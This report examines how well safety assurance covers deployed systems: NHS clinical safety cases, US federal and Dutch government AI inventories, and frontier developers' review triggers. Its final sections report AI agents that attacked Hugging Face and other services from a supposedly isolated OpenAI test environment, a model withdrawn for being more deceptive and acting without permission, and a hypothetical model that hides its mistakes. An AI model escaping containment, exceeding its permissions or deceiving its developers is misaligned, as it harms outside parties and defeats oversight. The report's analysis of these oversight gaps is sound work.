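No central body monitors compliance, so the researchers used freedom of information requests, which public bodies must answer by law. In February and March 2025 they wrote to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards in England. Trusts run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services, and the boards plan local care. The researchers asked each organisation how many systems it used and how many had both safety cases, only one, or neither.

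By June, 204 organisations had responded and 178 of them had given totals, which added up to 14,747 deployments. Some totals were rough. If a trust wrote "more than 100", the researchers recorded 101. Ten answers like this account for about 12% of the deployments.

Fewer organisations could say which systems had safety cases, and some answered only part of the question, so each result has its own denominator.

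| Safety cases on record | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only (DCB0129) | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Organisation's own only (DCB0160) | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The fairest single figure for reported coverage is 17.3%, because it counts only systems with both of the safety cases the law requires. Counting systems with just the organisation's own case, which covers the setting where patients encounter the system, would raise the figure to about 22%.

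The median organisation had both cases for 25.6% of its systems. This is higher than the overall 17.3% because organisations with many systems tended to have lower coverage. For example, if one board has both cases for 5 of its 10 systems and a large trust has them for 19 of its 190, their average coverage is 30%, but only 24 of the 200 systems, or 12%, have both. Hospital and other provider trusts, which had 97% of the deployments, reported 16.7% coverage, compared with 30.8% for ambulance trusts and 39.8% for integrated care boards.

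The claim that made the news was that more than 10,000 NHS systems have no documented safety assurance. Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* gave it as a finding, but it is an extrapolation. Organisations reported 5,982 such systems. Oskrochi and colleagues then assumed that the share was the same among all 14,747 deployments and arrived at 10,470. (70.1% of 14,747 is actually about 10,340, a small discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

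That assumption is shaky, because about 30 organisations gave a total but couldn't say how many of their systems had both cases, and they averaged about three times as many deployments as the organisations that could. They must include the trust with the most systems in the survey, 1,115, since the largest in the coverage figures had 671. Together they had 5,455 of the 14,747 deployments. Overall coverage would be 48% if all 5,455 had both cases and 11% if none did. Larger organisations generally reported lower coverage, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 11%.

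The published 95% interval for coverage, 16.6% to 18.1%, accounts for none of this and is far too narrow. It also assumes that the 9,292 deployments are independent, although systems in the same trust share a safety officer and working practices.

### Three systems or 1,115

Differences in size probably do not explain why the totals vary so much. Of the 134 provider trusts that gave a total, 21 reported ten systems or fewer, and three of those reported only three. A trust treating patients in 2025 is unlikely to have had only three pieces of software in scope. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). Another wrote that people often define health IT as systems that directly manage clinical care, such as records and prescribing tools.

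Twenty-five other organisations replied without giving any figures. Some said they didn't hold the information, and others said that collecting it would take too long, in some cases because they had no "central register for clinical systems". Another 35 never replied.

If the organisations behind the 17.3% counted only two-thirds of their in-scope systems, and the uncounted third had no safety cases, true coverage would be about 11.5%. Oskrochi and colleagues think the number of systems needing assurance is probably much higher than organisations reported. But they didn't search any hospital for unlisted systems, so nobody knows how large the correction should be.

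The figures could also understate coverage. A trust that reported hundreds of systems may have included systems for stock control and staff rotas, which probably fall outside the later guidance. If few of those had safety cases, coverage of the systems that affect direct care could be higher than the trust's overall figure.

The same uncertainty applies to the 13 organisations that reported both cases for every system. Eight were integrated care boards, and the typical board in the survey had only three systems. The other five were trusts, the largest with 50 systems. If its list was complete, that trust is the best evidence that an organisation of moderate size can achieve full coverage. Another 16 organisations reported no safety assessment for any of their systems.

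### Missing documents and weak ones

A system without a safety case on file may still have one. One organisation said that it didn't ask for the manufacturer's case when buying systems, because suppliers should provide it by default, and that it kept no record of the cases it received. The survey would count its systems as lacking DCB0129 assurance even if every manufacturer had done the work. Poor record-keeping is a much weaker explanation for a missing DCB0160 case, because the hospital has to write that one itself. A case that nobody can find is also of little use to a ward manager who wants to know what to do when the system fails.

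Poor safety cases, however, could make the survey overstate coverage. The researchers asked only whether the documents existed, and they mention examples that were barely altered templates, copies from another organisation or cases that nobody had updated after the system changed. The survey counts such documents, but they may not be valid for the system in use. The share of deployments with two valid cases is therefore probably below 17.3%, even among the systems that organisations listed, unless many organisations had sound cases that they failed to record.

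The survey also gives every system equal weight. The researchers had no data on the size or complexity of each system, so they couldn't tell whether a trust's missing safety cases were for prescribing and records systems, whose faults can kill people, or for minor tools.

The survey also doesn't measure harm. The paper lists serious software failures, including errors in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator, that affected up to 270,000 patients over seven years. Because a fault can go unnoticed for that long, the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that a system is safe. The example doesn't show, however, that a safety case would have caught the errors.

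Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in finding a large gap in compliance. Oskrochi sells his services as a clinical safety officer, and his co-author Keith Grimes owns Curistica, a consultancy that advises NHS bodies and technology companies on clinical safety. But the figures came from the NHS organisations, which had good reason to present themselves well. The researchers withheld their dataset because it could embarrass those organisations. Anyone who doubts the totals could rebuild much of the dataset, since public bodies normally publish their replies to information requests.

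### Too few safety officers

*Unfit for the future?* (Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers in BMJ Innovations, uses the same survey to examine why coverage was so low. It gives slightly higher totals of 14,848 systems and 211 responses, probably because a few more organisations had replied. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, 163 organisations reported their clinical safety officers' hours. The average was about one full-time post per organisation, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at integrated care boards.

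Even this is probably too generous. Many officers did the work alongside other duties, and 11 organisations added it to the job of a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has the authority to stop an unsafe system but little time to read hazard logs. Another 22 organisations couldn't say how much time they spent on the standards.

The average provider trust reported 107 systems, and at the national rate about 84 of them would have no DCB0160 case. If a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year, a trust with 1.3 posts has 2,080 hours a year. With no time set aside for new systems or updates, clearing the backlog would take about eight years at 200 hours per case, as in the earlier examples, or about ten months at 20 hours per case.

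The organisations' comments pointed to three causes besides the shortage of officers' time: poor understanding of the standards, weak oversight, and checks that happened too late. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* describes how these reinforce each other. An organisation that doesn't know which systems need a safety case is less likely to keep track of them, so it tends to assess a system only when something prompts it to. For instance, one trust that started its safety process in 2022 decided to apply it only to new systems and upgrades.

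The explanation is plausible, but it comes from short written comments that the researchers couldn't follow up with interviews. They also interpret some evidence harshly. Of the 37 organisations that claimed a legal exemption from answering, most cited cost and time, which the researchers take as a sign of immature safety management. That seems fair when answering would have taken too long because the organisation had no list to answer from. A few organisations cited the exemptions for crime prevention or for health and safety, which suggests that whoever answered didn't know what clinical safety meant.

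Both papers leave out general practice and adult social care, where the standards also apply. A GP surgery is much smaller than a hospital trust and less likely to have its own safety officer, so coverage could well be worse in general practice.

### AI note-taking tools

The best-documented case of AI running in the NHS without the required assessments involves note-taking tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology. These tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face to face care* (2026) puts the time saved at up to two or three minutes per patient, or around an hour for a doctor who sees 25 people in a day. The danger is that a draft could leave out the "no" when a patient says "no chest pain", and a tired doctor may sign it.

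NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, encouraged doctors to use these tools in April 2025. On 9 June it warned them against using unapproved ones, according to Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software*. In its letter, quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*, it said a number of non-compliant tools were "still being widely used in clinical practice". It told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that didn't meet its standards. Liability would fall on the trust, the practice or the individual clinician, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

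A summary by SSLMCs, a group of local medical committees, lists a DCB0160 risk assessment and a data protection assessment among the steps required before deployment. Many clinicians seem not to have known this. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS’s digital blind spot*, wrote that the letter had exposed how many were unaware of their legal obligations. (Grimes also owns shares in Tortus, which makes one of these tools.)

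Nobody appears to have published a count of the tools in use without a safety case. The 2025 survey can't provide one because it didn't cover GP surgeries, and the trusts' totals probably leave out doctors' private subscriptions.

In January 2026 NHS England launched a public registry of suppliers that declare they meet its requirements on clinical safety, technology and data protection. HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026) names the first 19, including Tortus, and the number has since grown to 30. NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on what suppliers submit and does not endorse any supplier.

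NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* saves each hospital from having to find out which suppliers claim to comply. But it doesn't list deployments, and it leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation, so a surgery can choose a listed product and still break the law by using it without a DCB0160 case. A worked example would help the surgery write that case. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises example safety cases and hazard logs during 2026 and 2027, but by then many surgeries will already have been using the tools for a year or more.

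### The review of the standards

NHS England is reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 and ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards*. It does not appear to have published its conclusions yet.

Few critics want to abolish the standards. Flashman (2026), who works for the charity Patient Safety Learning, calls them the right instrument in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, but says organisations have reduced them to procurement paperwork. Flashman wants safety officers to have more time, authority and protection. Oskrochi and colleagues ask for a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for trusts to share their own assessments. The database would quickly fix the problem of existing cases that hospitals never recorded,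 but it wouldn't show which hospitals use each product, so it would do little to find missing DCB0160 cases.

The researchers' most useful proposal is outside enforcement by the Care Quality Commission, which already inspects hospitals in England. Its inspectors would have to start from the programs staff use on the wards rather than the trust's own list, or the trust with three systems could pass easily.

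## What auditors and outsiders found missing from government AI inventories

Researchers had to write to every NHS organisation to learn how many systems each one ran. In the United States, most federal agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses, which outsiders can check for gaps. The White House budget office (OMB) published the combined list for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It is the largest public inventory of government AI.

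AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, contains 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies. Agencies classified 445 of these as high-impact, a label that requires them to test and review those uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) has the same totals. Other published figures differ, mostly for reasons a reader can work out.

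| What is counted | Lower figure | Higher figure | Probable reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies, 2025 | 41 | 56 | Some agencies replied but listed no individual uses |
| Uses, 2024 | 1,757 | 2,133 | Some entries arrived late |
| Growth from 2024 to 2025 | 69% | 105% | The two figures for 2024 |
| Uses deployed or in pilot, 2025 | 1,480 | 1,818 | 338 entries give no recognised stage |

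Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 56 agencies and 105% growth from a baseline of 1,757 uses. That baseline was the total on OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) page in mid-December 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the later total of 2,133. The December page therefore omitted more than a sixth of the uses that agencies eventually reported for that year.

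The last row has the clearest explanation. The stages in AI Analytics' table add up to 3,273 uses, which leaves 338 unaccounted for. Adding those 338 to the 1,480 deployed and pilot uses gives 1,818, the figure in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). That figure apparently includes every use that wasn't marked as planned or retired. The explanation for the 56 agencies is a guess, based on the rule that agencies without AI also had to notify OMB.

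### How much of the growth is real

Agencies reported 1,478 more AI uses in 2025 than in the later total for 2024. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency hadn't greatly changed its use of AI but had started listing research projects it previously left out, partly because the reporting requirements had changed.

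Excluding NASA, the increase is 51% rather than 69%. The Department of Energy's list also more than quadrupled, to 340 uses. The department had attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to a clearer definition of research. Excluding both agencies, the increase is about 40%.

Another change makes the growth look too small. In 2025 OMB let agencies report everyday commercial tools in consolidated form, so an office that started using an AI transcription tool might add nothing to the total of 3,611. Nine agencies reported uses for the first time, according to Brookings, which could make the growth look too large because some of those uses may have been running for years.

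The best evidence of real growth comes from start dates. In June 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses on its internal inventory, 84 of which it had begun in the previous three years. These figures somewhat exaggerate the trend because a list of active uses leaves out older projects that the agency has closed.

Following individual entries from one year to the next would be more reliable, but many have no stable identifier. Brookings matched a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, which leaves roughly half of the 2024 list unmatched. Agencies must list a retired use for one more year, but the 2025 inventory has only 314 retired uses. The other unmatched uses may have new names, belong in the consolidated list or no longer meet the criteria for inclusion. Some agencies may also have dropped systems that are still running,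 and readers couldn't identify those cases from the public files.

### What the tax agency left out

GAO, the congressional audit office, tested the completeness of the IRS's AI inventory. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), auditors checked the June 2025 inventory for blank fields and inconsistent dates, read other documents for signs of unlisted AI, and interviewed the responsible officials. GAO didn't draw a random sample, so it couldn't estimate how many systems were missing in total.

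| Kind of error | What GAO found at the IRS |
|---|---|
| Missing systems | A contractor's identity checks; several tools for building criminal cases |
| Late entries | 43 uses that began before August 2022 but weren't listed until 2023 or later |
| Several uses in one entry | A model that three units used for different audits; two separate programming tools |
| Not AI | Entries that the IRS later deleted |
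| Incomplete entries | Over 25% with no expected benefit; nearly 10% with no status or stage of development |

The company ID.me verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me used AI in its service, so asking staff to list their AI could not have found this system.

The criminal investigators use tools from outside companies to gather information online and help build cases against suspects. They knew that these tools used AI and that the IRS had an approval process for AI, but told GAO they didn't realise the process covered tools under contract. IRS policy required all AI to be on the internal inventory, but neither the policy nor the agency's requests for entries mentioned contractors or law enforcement. The investigators also worried about revealing their methods to colleagues outside law enforcement. They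 now plan to add seven uses to the inventory.

GAO suggests listing such tools briefly in the main inventory and keeping the details in a restricted one. This is a good compromise because an official checking for missing reviews needs to know that a tool exists and who owns it, but not which websites it searches.

GAO probably found only some of the omissions. About 80% of the listed uses involved a contractor, yet by May 2025 the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. Procurement officials said that contracts often describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology, but a colleague who had tried keyword searches thought they would work. The IRS had also bought software that could search the full text of contracts, and had listed it on the AI inventory.

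The late entries give a rough estimate of how incomplete the early inventory was. The IRS listed 10 uses in August 2022. If all 43 late entries belonged on that list, the agency had listed 10 of the 53 known uses, or 19%. The true share could be higher, because some of the 43 may have been exempt research or too sensitive to publish, and the IRS told GAO that the rules on what to include had changed. It could also be lower, because the 43 include only uses that the IRS eventually found.

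A delay can leave a system unlisted for much of its working life. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a program that looks for employees who might misuse IRS systems, but didn't add it to the inventory until June 2025.

### An agency that reported nothing

The Small Business Administration reported no AI uses from 2021 to 2023 because it believed it had none to report publicly. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the agency had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Officials explained that they had asked about AI uses only within the office of the chief information officer.

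In 2024 the agency introduced a form for every office and compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses at various stages. Some may have been new, but the change shows that a report of zero means little unless the agency also says whom it asked. The agency promised on its website to publish the list by December 2024 but never did. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, or whether OMB had received the list. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions.

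The inventory that the agency finally published in March 2026 gives 2025 operational dates for seven uses, but officials told GAO that all seven were in early development and had no users yet. An outsider calculating coverage from the public file could wrongly count all seven as operational. The agency accepted GAO's recommendation to write procedures for its inventory, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), would require it to carry out the recommendation.

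GAO's earlier government-wide audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was less able to find missing systems because the auditors worked mainly from what agencies had reported. It covered 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

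Since then, OMB has published the inventories as one file, which makes them far easier to compare. Agencies have been slower to fill them in properly. When the Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had fixed the problems, GAO still found gaps. In 2025, 62 IRS entries had at least one fault.

Omissions in the inventories also affect studies that use them as data. GAO reported in July 2025 that generative AI use at selected agencies had grown about ninefold in a year, based on its review of the inventories that 11 agencies had submitted to OMB. That figure would leave out any chatbot that agency staff were using but nobody had listed.

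### Entries to split, keep or delete

GAO and the IRS disagreed about what counts as one use of AI. The IRS developed a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose taxpayers whose returns looked risky. The IRS kept a single inventory entry because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each unit deals with different taxpayers and the risks may differ.

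GAO has the better argument, at least for measuring coverage. A review of the research audits might not consider what happens to a small business that the model wrongly flags, but if the three units share one inventory entry, that review would appear to cover all of them. Their other dispute, over a tool that translates old computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about the code, matters less. The IRS had listed the two together because programmers use them for the same work.

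GAO found that five units had between them at least six tools, from different vendors, for extracting data from paper tax forms. The overlap may have wasted money, but each tool was a separate system that could fail in its own way, so deleting five of the entries as duplicates would have made the inventory less complete. In another case, two units had each built a tool to analyse the same tax form. The team behind the newer tool said it might have built on the older one if it had known about it sooner. Staff have more reason to keep an inventory accurate if it can save them from duplicating work.

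Deciding what counts as AI is harder, partly because federal guidance on the question has changed. The 2023 guidance told agencies to include every regression model, however simple, but the 2024 guidance did not. An agency could therefore add a statistical formula to its inventory one year and remove it the next without changing how it used the formula. The Department of the Interior wrote in its 2025 compliance plan that the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion" among staff, according to FedScoop.

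An agency should remove an entry that isn't AI from its count, but should check first whether the system needs some other review.

The team that ran the IRS's AI inventory lost over three-quarters of its staff in 2025, suspended its quality reviews and began accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. The team said it preferred a partial entry to none. That seems right, because a partial entry at least identifies a system that someone can follow up on. But an entry that omits the system's stage of development can't be counted in a coverage figure until someone finds out whether the system is running.

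### High-impact uses that agencies ruled out

The 2025 inventory has a category for uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact but decided were not. It contains 110 uses, compared with 445 that agencies classified as high-impact. AI Analytics warns that searching the file for "high-impact" returns both groups, which inflates the count to 555.

The 2024 rules for high-risk uses covered AI that controlled or "significantly influence[d]" an outcome, while the 2025 rules cover AI that is the principal basis for one. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept their high-risk status, 32 lost it, and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department uses for law enforcement, and the downgraded uses included tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis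 for a decision.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision-making. Friedler worked on the previous administration's AI policy, so she isn't a neutral judge of its replacement, but her test would be much easier for an auditor to apply.

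The 32 downgrades don't prove that agencies misclassified anything, because the rule had changed. A threat-triage tool might only rank reports for an agent who reads every one, but if agents never get to the lowest-ranked reports, the ranking effectively determines which threats nobody investigates.

Differences between agencies also suggest places to check.

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
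|---|---|---|---|
| National Credit Union Administration | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Department of Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research, and that it had identified three potentially high-impact uses but decided that they didn't meet the criteria. The health department's figure of two high-impact uses out of 447 is harder to explain. Some difference from Veterans Affairs is reasonable, because Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals while the health department does much more funding and regulation, but the figure is so low that an outside reviewer should start there.

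In their 2025 compliance plans, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency each reported having no high-impact AI and briefly described how they would assess future uses. These are small or specialised bodies, so the claim may well be true, but checking it would require their full lists of AI uses and the reason for each classification.

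The public file can't give a reliable coverage figure even for the uses that kept the high-impact label. AI Analytics counts 37 high-impact uses with a completed impact assessment, 91 with one in progress and 317 with no answer. The completed assessments cover 8% of these 445 uses, but OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses, so some of the blanks are legitimate.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. This is a serious failure of reporting, but it doesn't show that 85% went without review. A use counts toward that figure if even one answer is missing, and an agency may have completed an assessment without recording it in the inventory. Veterans Affairs has nearly half of all high-impact uses, so its reporting habits have a large effect on any government-wide figure. Friedler noted that the department had published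 more about its safeguards in 2024.

### What agencies may lawfully leave out

Besides the exemptions for defence, intelligence and most research, OMB lets agencies leave out AI in national security systems. An agency can also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public if the law allows, such as under a freedom of information exemption. OMB forbids agencies from withholding a use to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law.

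AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA. This count can understate lawful secrecy because it covers only uses that still appear in the public file in some form. The IRS audit gives a better idea of how much an agency can leave out. In December 2024, the public could see 49 IRS uses, while the agency's internal inventory had 107. By June 2025, 65 of its 126 active uses were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research.

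An outsider who finds an IRS tool missing from the public list can't assume that the IRS forgot it, because agencies can withhold uses that are exempt. Agencies could make this easier to judge by publishing the number of uses they withhold under each exemption. OMB already requires a count like this for waivers, which let an agency skip a safety requirement for a particular use. The agency must publish how many uses have a waiver, even if it keeps the uses themselves secret.

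Brookings notes that the inventories also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative that began in 2025. OMB's list of exclusions doesn't mention the initiative, so those uses may be omissions rather than permitted exclusions.

### The Dutch survey

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit compiled its own list by asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they were using or had used. The full report in Dutch, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, records that all 70 replied. They declared 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were experimental.

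Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list. Even if all 22 were among the 120 in use, the register would have covered only about 18% of those. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* points out that not every AI system has to be in the register, so the gap isn't necessarily a failure to comply.

Whether a system has to be in the register depends partly on its risk, and the risk ratings were weak. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Slides by van Noordt (2024), who works at the Court of Audit, show that organisations rated most systems as minimal risk without a formal assessment. One organisation told the auditors, "we expect we'll have to reclassify some systems". The Court also concluded that organisations have an incentive to choose a low rating. An organisation could therefore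 leave a system out of the register without having formally assessed its risk.

In a reply to members of parliament published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the government agreed that a thorough risk analysis was important. It pointed to existing assessment methods and to the coming duty under the EU's AI Act. The EU has since postponed that duty for stand-alone high-risk systems.

The survey could find systems missing from the register only if somebody in the organisation knew about them and recognised them as AI, so it would probably have missed another case like ID.me. It also left out military and intelligence systems and employees' own use of tools such as ChatGPT, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024).

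### Building a rival list from outside

People outside government can also compile inventories without waiting for agencies to declare their systems. Two projects called Tracking Automated Government, one in Canada and one in Britain, do this using contracts, information requests and news reports.

A researcher might find a contract for software that "prioritises claims for review", ask the agency under freedom of information law whether staff use it, and look for news reports about people it has affected. The contract shows that the agency bought the software, but the agency may never have switched it on. If the agency answers the request, its reply can settle whether staff use the software. News reports may describe the harm without naming the product, and they tend to cover systems that have already gone wrong.

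A researcher can't simply compare the total on an outside list with the official total. Suppose an outside list has 60 systems and only 25 of them are in the official inventory. The researcher checks the other 35 and finds that 10 follow fixed rules and don't meet the official definition of AI, 8 are no longer in use and 7 are lawfully exempt. The agency has therefore failed to list only 10 of the 35. Leaving out the other 25 isn't evidence that it broke the inventory rules, though those systems may still matter to the people they affected. The researcher also can't use capture-recapture on the two lists if the outside one began with names from the official one.

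Outsiders also have less access than auditors. GAO could interview the IRS officials who managed the ID.me contract, while a researcher with a copy of the contract would have had to guess. But outsiders can choose systems that affect the public and check them every year, whereas GAO took nearly two years to audit one agency. An outsider's list is especially useful if the researcher publishes the evidence for each entry, because the agency can then add the system, correct the description or explain which exemption applies.

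## What AI developers' reviews cover, from training to deployment

Most US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses. The companies that build the most capable models instead publish policies on when they will test a model and how they will respond to the results. Such a policy covers a stage of a model's life only if reaching that stage triggers a review. Several serious failures in 2026 happened where no adequate review had taken place. Most of them occurred in test environments, the supposedly closed systems where developers try out a model's abilities.

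### Which stages trigger a review

The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found that leading developers typically plan to evaluate their models during training, before deployment and after it. How completely these evaluations cover a model's use depends largely on what "deployment" means. If it means release to customers, a developer can use a new model for months on its own code and servers before the next planned evaluation.

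OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy from April 2025 that the company is now rewriting, sets rules based on how dangerous a model's abilities are. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The policy also requires safeguards during development, but only for models that reach the higher Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) quotes the policy's commitment to halt further development at that point until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

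OpenAI finds out whether a model is Critical by testing it, so the tests have to run before the result that would require safeguards around them. The company decided on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Its agents had already attacked outside organisations from a test environment in July.

To meet its legal duties, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California law and as a public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. It includes no test for deciding which internal uses are covered.

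The table compares the May framework with the rules OpenAI added in the autumn. "Open" means the May text has no definite trigger for that stage.

| Stage | May 2026 framework | Added in September and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Open; assessment "may" take place during development | Safety case before frontier reinforcement learning starts or continues |
| Test environment | Open | Approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent |
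| Internal deployment | Partly open; "in some cases" | Safety review before a model leaves the research stage |
| Public release | Evaluations, and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk | Safety review before release |
| Later modification | Updated report if the risk materially changes; a decision every six months on whether to update | Plans to pause training runs if a new problem may invalidate their safety case |

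The May framework requires the written justification to include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. A reviewer can then check whether any of those conditions have occurred.

One weakness in the rules on later changes is that OpenAI can skip an update because of a planned release that may not happen. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. In September, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently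 Aligned*. A developer that had skipped an update because of a release it later cancelled would need to reopen the decision, or an outdated report could stay in place for months.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different triggers for safety reviews. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before external launch once a model reaches a "critical capability level". In September 2025 the company extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. A periodic report can cover internal use that a release-based trigger would miss, but a new use may run for months before the next report. Neither approach triggers a review when a team sets up a new test environment.

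### Safety cases for training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. The model may already be able to write and run code during this training, so it could do damage long before anyone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that a safety case is hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

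The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run.
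5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect at once.

The senior leaders in charge of the run would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors would have enough access to verify its contents. OpenAI says it is already implementing these recommendations.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a much stronger check than a vote, in which the head of safety could lose to two research leaders who want the run to finish on time. All three still work for the company that bears the cost of a delay, whereas an offshore operator needed acceptance from a regulator with no stake in the oil. thezvi would ideally extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

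*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes a problem that the dissent report could help with. Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages. Under the September guidelines, a similar warning about a training run could go into the dissent report, and the team would have to answer it. The warning still couldn't stop the run unless a senior reviewer agreed with it.

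The guidelines start the argument during training, which also addresses part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism of AI safety cases. But the guidelines cover only one kind of training, so they can't keep a case up to date for the rest of a system's life.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a developer should be able to identify every downstream use of a model that it later finds to be misaligned, meaning that the model pursues something its developer did not intend. Most inventories would miss some of these uses. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another or to grade its answers, so a fault in the first can affect the second.

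Suppose a developer discovers that Model A has learned to hide its mistakes, after Model A has already written practice problems for Model B and graded Model C's answers, and Model C has generated data for Model D. Switching off Model A would not fix the other three, and even Model D may have a problem despite having had no direct contact with Model A. The developer needs a record that connects all four models, and should treat the safety cases for B, C and D as invalid until someone has checked what those models learned. Recording these links in an inventory requires one extra field for each model, listing the models that produced its data or graded its work.

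thezvi thinks that OpenAI would be miles ahead of current practice if it followed its guidelines in full, but that the result still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the reliance on listing risks, and would also like attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even if a safeguard stops them. Counting attempts seems right for coverage as well. A blocked attempt shows that someone's assumption about the model was wrong, and that assumption may appear in several other safety cases.

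### Test environments that developers trusted

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI had assumed that the test environment would contain them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that the company shouldn't rely on such isolation alone.

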